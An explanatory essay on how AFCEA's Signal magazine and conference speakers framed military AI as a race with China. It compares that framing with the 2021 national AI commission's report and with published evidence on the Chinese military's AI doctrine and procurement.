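# How AFCEA's Signal magazine presented military AI as a race between the United States and China

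## What are AFCEA and Signal, and what did the 2021 AI commission say about China?

AFCEA International (the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association) is a US-based non-profit association for people in the armed forces, government, industry and universities who work on military communications, computing and intelligence. It publishes Signal, a magazine and news site unrelated to the messaging app. Writers in Signal and speakers at AFCEA's conferences have described military artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China that the faster side will win.

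The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, made a similar argument in its final report of March 2021 and proposed budgets and deadlines for acting on it. The commission also wrote at length about the risks of weapons malfunctioning and crises escalating, and about tests that had not yet been devised. Its report therefore offers a standard against which to compare the magazine's coverage.

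### The association and its corporate backers

AFCEA was founded in 1946, and SIGNAL marked its 75th anniversary with a special report in *September 2021* (2021). The association has chapters in the United States and abroad, runs the TechNet conferences, and offers scholarships and professional training. Susan Lawrence reported record membership and record attendance at events such as TechNet Cyber in her 2026 farewell column as president, *The Future’s Bright for Our AFCEA Family*, but gave no figures. Her successor, Bruce Crawford, had sat on AFCEA's board. Both are retired Army lieutenant generals who served as the Army's chief information officer and later worked in industry.

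Companies pay for some of what AFCEA does. In *Entering the Chat*, his first column as president, Bruce Crawford congratulated the winners of a cyber writing award sponsored by the defense contractor MANTECH. A Lockheed Martin employee won the $5,000 first prize. In a conference transcript from DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, an AFCEA executive vice president welcomes the audience back from the exhibition floor, where they had been meeting "solution providers," AFCEA's term for vendors. The 2021 anniversary issue had a section in which companies presented their own technologies. These examples don't show how much of AFCEA's income comes from companies.

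Companies that join AFCEA, exhibit at its conferences and advertise in Signal sell technology to the armed forces, and they earn more when the armed forces buy more AI. This commercial interest is a good reason to check claims of urgency against other evidence, but it does not show why any particular general or reporter made such a claim. Officers who may have to fight China also have their own reasons to worry about it.

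### Whose words appear in Signal

Signal comes closest to stating its own views in its headlines, its choice of themes and the president's commentary. In his first column, Crawford named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as sources of state-sponsored cyber campaigns and told readers that their community "can out-innovate anyone anywhere at any time." His outlook is competitive, but he does not single out China or describe an AI race with it.

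Much of the rest reports what officials and executives said on stage or in interviews, and those claims are the speakers' own. Signal also prints opinion from contributors, who don't speak for the editors or the association. One example is Jennifer A. Miller's column on telework in the September 2021 issue.

A single article can blur these distinctions. AFCEA's *A Lack of Major Movement Toward Human-Machine Teaming* is a Signal report on a keynote by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the AI commission. He spoke at an AI summit that AFCEA's Washington, D.C. chapter organized. The article's first sentence states without attribution that the Pentagon needs autonomous systems and AI to counter its adversaries. The words "an expert says" appear only in the next sentence, which is about the military falling short. A later one-line paragraph about China's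 intention to be first in developing AI names no speaker, so a reader cannot tell whether the line is Work's or the reporter's.

Work himself urged the Pentagon to move faster and "run the race like we are losing it." If AI was going to change the character of warfare, he asked, where was the urgent change at scale? He said Chinese planners think in terms of "system destruction warfare," in which they care less about how many aircraft they shoot down than about breaking the network that connects an opponent's forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses a separate term, "intelligentized warfare," for a form of war in which militaries build AI into weapons, command and decision-making.

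The speech is a documented but weak link between AFCEA and the commission. Signal's article dates the keynote to 1 September without giving a year, so it is unclear whether Work made the argument before or after it appeared in the final report. The speech shows that a leading commissioner used the language of the race with an AFCEA audience and that Signal reported it to readers, but one speech cannot show that the commission shaped how Signal's staff wrote about China.

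### The commission and its warning about China

Congress set up the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the mandate covered national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use and ethical concerns. Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Work was vice chairman. The members also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so the technology industry had a stake in this report as well as in Signal. The commissioners issued interim reports in 2019 and 2020, held five public plenary sessions, and reached consensus on a final report. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021)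 puts its length at 756 pages.

The central warning of NSCAI's *Final Report*, given in its executive summary, was that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change." The report also warned that the U.S. military could lose its technical advantage over the same period unless it sped up adoption, meaning the regular use of AI rather than its invention. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. These statements do not claim that China was already ahead overall.

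The commission's warning was soon repeated in stronger terms. Eleven days after the report came out, four commissioners testified at a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Representative Elise Stefanik, who had championed the commission, said there that it had concluded China "will achieve superiority" within a decade if the United States did not solve its organizational and investment problems by 2025. The report's executive summary gives 2025 as a target for readiness and describes a Chinese lead as something that could happen. Work referred members to a classified annex for the intelligence on what competitors were doing with AI, so the public cannot check some of the evidence for the warning.

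The commissioners gave more than one reason for moving quickly. They argued that human operators without AI could not defend fast enough against drone swarms, missile attacks or cyber attacks that used it. They also argued that advances in AI build on themselves and give large advantages to whoever moves first. The executive summary asserts this second point without supporting it, and the point is in tension with Schmidt and Work's observation that AI is often open-source and spreads rapidly. If rivals can copy an advance quickly, a lead is worth less and is harder to keep.

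The commissioners also used race language in different ways. Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" that was intensifying the strategic contest with China. They described it as a contest of values, citing the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They also wanted the United States to race alongside partners toward benefits such as new vaccines, and the executive summary opens with the statement that the race for AI supremacy is not like the race to the moon. Still, Inside Defense, a trade news service, correctly observed that the commissioners approached most of their findings "through the lens of competition with China."

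### What "AI-ready by 2025" meant, and what it would cost

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined an AI-ready Defense Department as one whose troops have basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. A military could meet this standard without fielding any particular weapon. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to set readiness goals and define the architecture of a joint warfighting network by the end of 2021, and to give up systems ill-suited to AI-enabled war. They complained that the department was trying to adopt AI "without urgency," and they asked senior leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies."

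Andrea Peterson (2021) described the commission's spending proposals for the American Institute of Physics in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*. Defense spending on AI research would rise from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025. Non-defense spending would double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress's existing AI initiative aimed for little more than $1 billion a year across three civilian agencies. The two proposed targets add up to the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment." Some of the civilian money would pass through a new National Technology Foundation, whose budget would grow to $20 billion.

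About $35 billion more would go to making advanced chips in the United States. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology.

The commission's main organizational proposal was a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president. The commissioners considered the shortage of skilled people in government a worse obstacle than the shortage of funds, so they proposed a civilian reserve of technologists and a Digital Service Academy, whose graduates would have to work for the government for five years in return for free tuition.

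Congress and successive administrations fell far short of the commission's target for civilian research funding. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put federal non-defense spending on AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, when the commission's schedule called for $16 billion. The commissioners had planned for a race in which the government would pay for much of the research, but companies ended up paying for most of it. Private investment in AI in the United States had passed $109 billion in 2024.

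### Autonomous weapons

NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* covers weapons that can select and strike targets without further human intervention. The commissioners judged that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. In their view, once someone has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete it without approval at each step, with more frequent human checks in a changing setting such as a city than in a predictable one such as the open sea. They thought that requiring approval at every step could push commanders toward cruder, unguided weapons. They also saw a humanitarian benefit in better target recognition, and cited a study in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualty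 incidents that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

The commissioners expressed confidence in the Pentagon's existing procedures, especially Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. They were much less confident about Russia and China, which had published nothing equivalent and whose review processes were "secret, if they exist at all." The lack of published information supports uncertainty about Chinese practice better than it supports a finding of recklessness. The examples are also uneven. The commissioners cited Russian ground robots that had performed poorly in combat in Syria, but for China they cited exports of armed drones, including one that its manufacturer advertised as capable of autonomous strikes.

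The commissioners opposed a global ban on three grounds:

- States had been discussing the subject at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might be too vague to work or might catch weapons the United States already had.
- Nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside weapons, and no state was likely to allow that.
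- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, while a treaty would constrain the countries that keep their word and could divide the United States from allies who signed.

The commission was open to later limits on specific technologies if someone found a way to verify compliance, and it asked for research on how to do so.

The verification argument is weaker on its own than it seems, because the commissioners were willing to accept an unverifiable promise elsewhere. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. They conceded that nobody could check such a pledge, but said it might still reduce each side's fear that the others were automating their launch decisions, and so make each less tempted to automate its own. The nuclear pledge would restate existing American policy, whereas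 a ban on autonomous weapons would make the United States give up something the commissioners wanted it to have.

The commissioners wanted to talk to rivals because they worried about accidents. Autonomous systems may fail, or opposing systems may interact in ways that no one has tested, and faster fighting leaves less time to calm a crisis. They also recognized that competition could push states to field "new and untested systems." They therefore proposed discussing AI and crisis stability in the existing security dialogue with Russia and opening an equivalent dialogue with China. Beijing had resisted such talks for nearly a decade, though Chinese experts had recently taken part in unofficial meetings on the safety of military AI.

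In the talks, American officials would explain the danger of deploying unsafe systems, press for rigorous testing, and ask where each side thought a conventional conflict might suddenly escalate. The talks might in time produce an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "automated escalation tripwires" that would keep a conflict from escalating in certain situations unless a human decided to escalate it. The commissioners also raised the possibility of sharing safeguards against unauthorized use, as the United States had shared nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. If Russia and China refused the nuclear pledge, the United States was to mount an international pressure campaign against them.

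Outside specialists found the treatment of risk too narrow. Before the final report, the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other research groups had asked the commissioners to think well beyond traditional strategic concerns. After publication, a critic in Just Security, a law and policy journal, accepted the list of escalation risks but argued that the unpredictability behind them also endangers civilians, since the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target. The commissioners had discussed civilians mostly as people whom more accurate machines would spare.

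### Justified confidence

NSCAI covered testing in a separate chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The commissioners took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. Their case for safety was that leaders will not adopt AI systems that often fail or behave unpredictably, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. On this view, adoption depends on testing, and commanders have to decide how much confidence in the machine is enough in the circumstances.

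The commission found that AI systems of the time were often brittle near the limits of what they could do, and that developers had trouble predicting where those limits lay. Adversaries could also attack the systems directly, and people made matters worse by trusting machines too much in some settings and too little in others. The commission concluded that the government's methods for testing older equipment were not sufficient for AI, which needed "an entirely new type" of test and evaluation, the checks that show whether a system works as intended before and during use. It recommended continuous testing, new test ranges, common performance measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and equipment to monitor systems while they run. It also recommended that every agency critical to national security and every branch of the armed services appoint a full-time senior official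 for responsible AI, which only the Defense Department had at the time. Finally, it called for ways for staff to report irresponsible development and for people affected by AI systems to appeal.

This chapter is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' assurance, in the chapter on weapons, that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous systems. This is partly because the assurance concerned rules for legal review and senior approval, and the commissioners referred readers to the testing chapter for the changes still to come. But an official's approval is only as reliable as the test results behind it. The gap the commissioners identified outlasted the commission. Two years later, the National Academies' *Summary* (2023), from a study of test and evaluation for AI, quoted the call for an entirely new type of testing.

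## How did Signal and AFCEA speakers describe the competition with China?

AFCEA president Robert Shea described AI as a race with China roughly three years before the commission published its final report. In a *President's Commentary* subtitled "High Stakes in the Global AI Race," he wrote that the United States led in AI research "but the race is on to develop and wield AI advances." The column is undated, but Shea treated the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which opened in 2018, as new. Shea, a retired Marine lieutenant general, was writing as head of the association, so the race language is AFCEA's own rather than a guest's.

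### Democracy against dictatorship, 2018 to 2021

Shea wrote that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that its leaders could focus money and policy on the goal with little dissent. He wrote that countries less concerned with international law and individual rights would have "a straighter road to AI innovation." He ended by warning against yielding leadership to countries that "do not share their democratic values."

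The contrast between democracy and dictatorship gave Shea reason both to care who wins and to fear that China would. But a Chinese lead could be bad for free societies even if dictatorship does not help researchers, and some of the people Signal quoted in later years thought that dictatorship hinders them.

Members of AFCEA's Cyber Committee made a similar argument in a white paper, which Signal summarized in early 2021 in *China Posing Power Challenge*. They wrote that Communist Party control allows a unity of effort that democracies struggle to match. They expected China to export its "digital authoritarianism" along with its technology, and to build a new approach to warfare out of sensors, 5G networks and AI of the kind used in smart cities. The committee advised American defense officials to concede that Chinese military concepts might "in some cases" be ahead, but it did not extend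 this claim to AI technology in general.

Signal's Indo-Pacific issue came out in November 2021, eight months after the commission's report. The contents page, AFCEA's *November 2021* (2021), lists Kimberly Underwood's article *U.S. Response to China Will Define 21st Century* first. Underwood drew mainly on the US intelligence agencies' 2021 threat assessment and on Jennifer Zimdahl Galt, a diplomat who advised the US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. Galt said that how the United States conducts the competition "will be critical for defining the 21st century." The headline and subheading are a little stronger than the interview, although Galt's own language was also strong. The headline says "will define" without attributing the claim to anyone, while Underwood's opening paragraph says "may well determine." The subheading calls China the largest threat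 to the international order, whereas Galt called it "the most significant challenge."

AI appears once in Underwood's article, in a list of technologies that China wants, alongside biotechnology, quantum computing and secure communications. Galt also said that the United States did not aim to contain China and should keep lines of communication open.

*President's Commentary*, in the same issue, was more combative. Shea wrote it with Paul Fredenburgh, who had just become an AFCEA executive vice president after a career in the Army. They wrote that China was pushing "toward an endgame of global dominance" and urged more countries to join the Quad democracies (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) in resisting it. They also thought that the Chinese government was starting to lose control of its population and that its partnerships with Russia and North Korea were weak. They did not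 mention AI. The issue's only article under the heading of artificial intelligence, by Robert Ackerman, covered a federal auditor's guidelines on accountability. So the issue presented China as a grave danger without making AI the main field of competition.

### Speed and data at the 2023 House hearing

AFCEA's *AI*, Signal's report on a 2023 House Armed Services Committee hearing, is about China's strengths and weaknesses in artificial intelligence. It opens with the remark that the United States seems to face a "Manhattan Project moment." Most of the race language after that comes from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Wang told the committee that the impact of AI would be "similar to nuclear weaponry," and that AI was the main battleground in a conflict between freedom and authoritarianism. He said the winner in war would be the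 country able to "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into warfighting."

The nuclear comparison fits poorly with the claim about integration. The Manhattan Project built a new weapon, and its success gave the United States a monopoly for several years. In Wang's account, the winning country must adopt technology across its forces quickly and effectively, but it need not be the first to invent anything.

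Other versions of the claim leave out that qualification. A notice on AFCEA's site for *Project Convergence*, a US Army program of experiments with AI-enabled battle management, states that "whoever can see, understand, decide, and act first will win." The notice does not name China. It is also about how fast commanders act in a battle, whereas Wang was talking about how fast a military adopts technology over years.

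Wang also told lawmakers that "data is actually the ammunition in an AI war." He said the Defense Department creates more than 22 terabytes of data a day and wastes most of it. Signal's writer listed the remark among China's disadvantages because the witnesses believed the PLA did not produce data sets that large. Wang was therefore complaining that the United States was squandering a lead. The value of training data depends on whether it is accurate and relevant to the task, but the ammunition metaphor makes quantity sound decisive. Wang's argument also suited his company, which earned its money by making data usable.

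The witnesses worried about disinformation, slow American purchasing, China's access to Western data and its spending on AI, which Wang estimated was on track to be about three times the US government's. They also saw four Chinese weaknesses. China had less military data, was losing talented researchers to the West, and had limited access to advanced chips because of American export controls. Klon Kitchen of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies added that censorship and repression would bias the data China collects and ultimately limit its AI. Like Wang, Kitchen saw a contest between political systems, but he thought the Chinese system was a handicap, which directly contradicts Shea's "straighter road."

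### How a remark about quantum technology became a headline

On October 22, 2024, AFCEA's president, Susan Lawrence, moderated a panel on artificial intelligence and machine learning, "AI/ML as a Warfighting Advantage," at TechNet Indo-Pacific in Honolulu. Signal headlined its report on the panel *U.S. Trails China by a Decade in Quantum Computing*.

Theresa Melvin, a chief technology officer at the technology company Aerospike, said that China was "about a decade ahead of us on quantum," and attributed the gap to China never having fought a war on terror. Signal's reporter opened the article with the claim but did not attribute it: "The United States is a decade behind China in quantum computing." Melvin appears only in the next sentence, and the headline does not mention her. The opening sentence also drops her "about" and narrows "quantum," which can cover communications and sensors as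 well as computers, to computing.

The figure is one executive's estimate, and the article has no comparison of the two countries' machines to support it. A reader who saw only the headline would take it for an established fact. The reporter also wrote that it is "widely recognized" that Beijing has an advantage, but cited nobody. That claim came just after a note that others had debunked a Chinese newspaper's story about breaking military-grade encryption.

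The speakers agreed that the United States was ahead of China in the technology they had met to discuss. Tung Ho of the information services company Exovera said that Beijing was investing heavily in AI to make up for a disadvantage. Signal reported this lower in the article. The headline left out the panel's subject and named the only technology in which a panelist put the United States far behind.

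Trey Coleman, a retired Air Force colonel and the chief product officer of the communications technology company Raft, made the panel's argument for speed. In a war on the scale of one with China, he said, "the side that makes faster decisions, is the side that's going to win." He argued that faster decisions required AI and concluded, "We need to start training the models now." But the need for speed in battle justifies rushing to buy and build AI only if AI speeds up decisions without making them worse, and if a military that started a year later could not catch up. Coleman did not support either assumption in the quoted remarks. All five panelists whom Signal quoted worked for the kinds of companies that would gain from such purchases.

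Other accounts of the same conference had little or nothing about an AI race. In her *President's Commentary* for the conference, Lawrence accused China of coercion in the Pacific Islands, but her theme was partnership with the islanders, and she concluded that their future "is not a game." A summary by the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) lists AI among the topics as an "essential force multiplier" and does not name China.

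### "Menace" and disadvantage in 2025

Signal's editorial calendars, which list the themes of coming issues and give advertisers their deadlines, show how the magazine described China in its own words. AFCEA included "The PRC/China Menace" among the themes for 2025. In a calmer description below the title, it promised a close look at the Chinese government's technology investments and its use of technology to influence its own citizens and much of the world.

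The calendar's race language appears in a separate theme, on intelligence gathering, which describes the United States, its allies and its adversaries as all "racing to take advantage of artificial intelligence" and other technologies. This race has many entrants, and the calendar does not say who is ahead.

*The Great Firewall*, a short Signal article from early 2025, opens with the statement that China is "structurally disadvantaged in the technological race," especially in AI. The next sentence attributes this view to Dimitri Zabelin, founder of the consultancy Pantheon Insights. Zabelin pointed out that about 3.6 percent of the world's websites are in Chinese, compared with 56 percent in English, and that China has difficulty mass-producing chips more advanced than the 7-nanometer generation. He also said that the government restricts what Chinese language models may use. The quantum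 report likewise opens with an assertion and then gives its source, but here the assertion favors the United States, so the pattern looks more like a habit of news writing than an effort to alarm readers. The headlines differ more, since "The Great Firewall" does not indicate who is winning.

Zabelin still thought in terms of a race. He suggested that the United States could move ahead of China and Europe if the Trump administration removed "guardrails" on AI research. He also used "guardrails" to describe Chinese political censorship, although censorship and American research limits restrict different things for different reasons.

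Signal published much more alarming views a few months later in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, an article about a report by the intelligence company Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. Greg Levesque, Strider's chief executive, told reporters that the Chinese "view this as an existential race." Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the policy group and had been the AI commission's executive director, called the competition a zero-sum game and said, "Whoever ends up being the first will set the rules of the road." His old commission had wanted talks with China to prevent accidents and escalation. Such talks make sense only if the two countries share some interests, which a strictly zero-sum contest rules out.

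The headline adds "U.S. Must Catch Up, Experts Say." Yet the article's first sentence says that the United States should act "to safeguard technological leadership," which implies that it is still ahead. The article's main figure is that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. That total includes centers that were only planned, and Signal gave no comparable American figure. The experts called for matching China's urgency, but the headline turned this into a claim that the United States was behind.

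### The 2027 deadline

AFCEA's *2026 Editorial Calendar & Events* has a theme called "Countdown to 2027." In describing it, AFCEA refers to a "potential invasion" of Taiwan and asks whether Chinese exercises are rehearsals. The description of another theme, on the distances that American forces must cover in the Pacific, begins "With the People's Republic of China expected to invade Taiwan in 2027." AFCEA then asks whether emerging technologies will be "the answer." It describes the invasion as both possible and expected on the same page, without identifying who expects it.

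The 2027 date comes from a warning in 2021 by Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, that Xi Jinping had instructed the PLA to be ready to invade by that year, as the Taipei Times (2025) recounted. Such an instruction does not mean that Xi had decided to attack, and Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) noted that Beijing had also prepared for options short of invasion, such as a blockade. Davidson was a familiar speaker at AFCEA events. In a speech to the first virtual TechNet, published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, he recalled telling the same audience in 2019 about China's strategic threat to the region.

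AFCEA's president, Lawrence, wrote about the same theme of distance in more careful terms than the calendar. In her early 2026 *President's Commentary*, she said that Chinese hackers had prepared to disrupt the American response "in case China attacks Taiwan." Her column is mostly about networks and alliances and mentions AI only as one of several fields in which allies should keep innovating.

Giving a date for war makes the argument for speed much stronger. A system that will be ready in 2030 is of little use in an invasion that comes in 2027, however good it is. But if 2027 is only the year by which China wants to be able to invade, the same system may still deter or help win a war. How speakers describe 2027 therefore affects which technologies seem worth buying.

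AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), a brochure for advertisers, reprints the calendar with the line about an expected invasion. The brochure offers a full-page advertisement for $9,800 and, for $16,500, a two-page article by a professional writer on a topic the company chooses. It also reports a 2020 survey in which 20 percent of readers were evaluating or buying AI. AFCEA therefore used its list of themes, including the threat of war, to attract advertisers, though none of this shows that they influenced the sentence about Taiwan.

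The calendar's AI theme, "AI-Driven Warfare," does not mention China. Its description predicts that AI will give the military a strategic advantage and revolutionize cyber warfare. Crawford, Lawrence's successor, wrote in similar terms that summer in *President's Commentary*: "Military advantage belongs to those who rapidly field and integrate new capabilities." He added that the urgency had never been greater, and he referred to "adversaries" without naming any. By then the idea had spread well beyond AFCEA. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) identified the same premise, that the side that learns and fields fastest wins, as the basis of the latest US military AI strategy.

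### "A race we absolutely must win"

Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), described the competition as a race most plainly, at TechNet Augusta in August 2026. Signal's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The fact is that this is a race we absolutely must win," and repeats the line, attributed to him, in its subheading.

Kosiba described a race that covered competition with China and the advance of technology in general. Signal's report of his remarks does not mention AI. His examples of the threat were Chinese companies that gave Iran's military satellite-type mapping intelligence for attacks on bases, Chinese drone technology in Russian hands, and Chinese suppliers of chemicals for illegal drugs. He said that China was acting against American interests almost everywhere, from Greenland to the Korean Peninsula. Faster AI adoption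 would not obviously help with all of these problems, and some, such as the drug trade, are hardly races.

He also believed that the United States had "the edge" because Americans could out-innovate the Chinese and were better at integrating technology. His practical message to the companies in the audience was that the NSA wanted to become easier to do business with. It was using "other transaction authorities," agreements that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules, for its most urgent work.

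Headlines from other AFCEA conferences suggest that Signal often covered China and AI separately. Coverage pages for *TechNet Indo-Pacific* (2021), *Technet Indo-Pacific 2023 Coverage* (2023), *TechNet Indo-Pacific 2025 Coverage* (2025) and the *2026 Intelligence & National Security Summit Coverage* (2026) list 35 headlines. Four mention China, five mention AI and none mentions both. The four that mention China are all from 2021 and 2023. The strongest is "China Makes No Secret of Desire for World Dominance," a claim by Indo-Pacific Command's intelligence director that Signal credited to him only in the subheading. The only 2023 headline that mentions AI is "Looking Past the AI Hype."

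The count is small, and it excludes indirect references to China and the 2024 conference that produced the quantum headline. China appears in none of the eleven headlines that AFCEA listed for the 2025 conference, but one subheading is a call for American personnel to take more risks "to stay ahead of their adversaries." The conference was about the Indo-Pacific, so readers would almost certainly have understood China to be the main adversary.

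## How well does this picture match what is known about the Chinese military's use of AI?

Public evidence about the PLA's use of AI comes mostly from the writings of Chinese officers and engineers and from military procurement requests. It shows a broad and serious effort to use AI in war, but does not show that China is ahead of the United States in military AI. American intelligence agencies do not think China plans to invade Taiwan in 2027.

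### What Chinese authors mean by intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three stages. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, defines them as follows. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons comparable in number and quality to those of other major militaries. Informatization uses information technology to connect those weapons and collect data from them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the resulting mass of data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Each stage depends on the one before. For example, AI is of little use if the weapons produce no usable data.

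In practice the stages overlap. Bresnick (2024) writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 2017 congress that the PLA should achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and in the same speech urged it to speed up intelligentization. Takagi (2025) writes instead, in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, that the concept did not come up at the 2017 congress and that Xi used the word three times at the next one, in 2022. Either way, intelligentization was official policy before 2022. China's 2019 defense white paper noted the PLA's growing attention to "intelligence" in warfare, and under the five-year plan that began in 2021, the military was to develop all three stages together.

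As of 2024 the PLA had not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick considers its definitions purposefully vague. Outsiders therefore have to work out what "intelligentized war" means from Chinese authors. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the American research organization CNA, surveyed 52 articles that party, government and PLA media published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the authors did not explicitly define the term, but described a new stage of warfare that relies on AI and autonomy and combines human and machine intelligence.

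Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, looked for more specific ideas in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. He read about 370 articles on military theory from 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. The most common use he counted was decision-making, which 40 articles discussed. Some writers expected AI to take over in phases, first advising commanders, for example by finding similar wars in history, then drafting whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally directing the fighting.

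Another 27 articles dealt with unmanned weapons. They described future swarms of simple machines that would coordinate without a central controller, as bees do, and together do what no single machine could. Some writers hoped autonomous weapons would take control of the deep sea and attack ships from below, so that a weaker navy could challenge a stronger one.

Chinese authors disagree about how much control people would keep. Most of those in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey thought humans would stay in command, especially of strategy, but have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Many seemed to draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. A minority thought war would become so fast and complex that machines would replace people completely.

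The PLA also wants to influence an opponent's judgment through what it calls "cognitive domain operations." Writers in *PLA Daily* proposed using AI to profile people from their online behavior, much as advertisers do, and then to send them tailored disinformation and deepfakes. The writers cited by Pollpeter and Kerrigan also proposed attacking the data and algorithms that an enemy relies on to understand a battle.

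Much of this resembles what speakers say at AFCEA conferences. Chinese authors also expect the side that decides faster to gain the initiative, and some call data the "new oil," much as Alexandr Wang of Scale AI called it ammunition. The resemblance is good evidence that the two militaries are competing over similar technology, but weaker evidence that speed wins wars, since authors on both sides may be making the same mistake.

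### What Chinese experts worry about

Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that many Chinese experts feared the PLA trailed the US military in both developing and fielding AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates or defense industry researchers wrote 36 of the 59. The experts complained of inadequate sensors, poor handling of military data, and weak standards and testing. They also doubted that networks would stay secure and connected in a major war.

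Some also worried that untrustworthy AI might fire on friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. Robert Shea of AFCEA had expected such a government to have a "straighter road" to AI, but these authors described many engineering problems, and Bresnick thought the American military shared several of them.

Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticizing the PLA in public, so the doubts they do express deserve attention. But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, which means they can't show how common such doubts are among Chinese experts. He also counted recommendations for future work as evidence of present weakness, although an engineer who calls for better sensors may mainly want funding for them. Some authors had no access to secret programs, and all of them wrote before DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released their current language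 models.

The writers Takagi read in 2023 had similar worries, including weapons that escape human control and fighting so fast that political leaders lose control of a crisis. They also saw a problem with training AI for war at all, because data from reconnaissance and intercepted messages comes without labels and enemies deliberately fill it with deception. Yet some wanted to press ahead because they expected AI to produce new forms of war in which the old problems would no longer matter. One of them recalled that horse manure was a grave problem in London until cars replaced the horses. Takagi compared such hopes to the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win a war, which the Second World War disproved.

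RAND's more recent survey found less concern about some of these dangers. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles that PLA-affiliated journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. The main theme was the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it, which the Chinese writers wanted AI to make faster and cheaper. They still complained of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and officers who did not understand AI, but they paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control, two concerns Takagi had found in *PLA Daily*. Chinese writers may have become less cautious as AI improved, or the RAND team may have read different articles. Nobody has followed the same publications over the whole period, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

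### What the PLA has tried to buy

Articles of this kind show what their writers hope and fear, but Wang and colleagues warn that PLA units may do something quite different. Procurement requests are better evidence of intent, because they show that a unit wants something and is prepared to pay for it.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), also from CSET, is the largest public study of such requests. It collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 and closely examines those for command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. PLA units wanted software to help officers choose targets, to predict unrest from news and social media, and to generate and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for ways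 to detect American ships and submarines or counter American space systems.

Most of the requests had relatively small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes, and wants to attract commercial firms that have not worked for it before. They also report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, so some of the demand comes from a long-standing internal problem.

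The figure of 9,000 includes requests for virtual reality equipment, data management and smart manufacturing as well as AI models, and the researchers found none for major weapons systems. But it excludes secret programs, which probably include the most advanced military projects. The researchers did not count requests by task, so the study does not measure how much of the PLA's effort goes into targeting. Their work is also hard to check because the original documents are no longer online and the researchers omitted citations to them.

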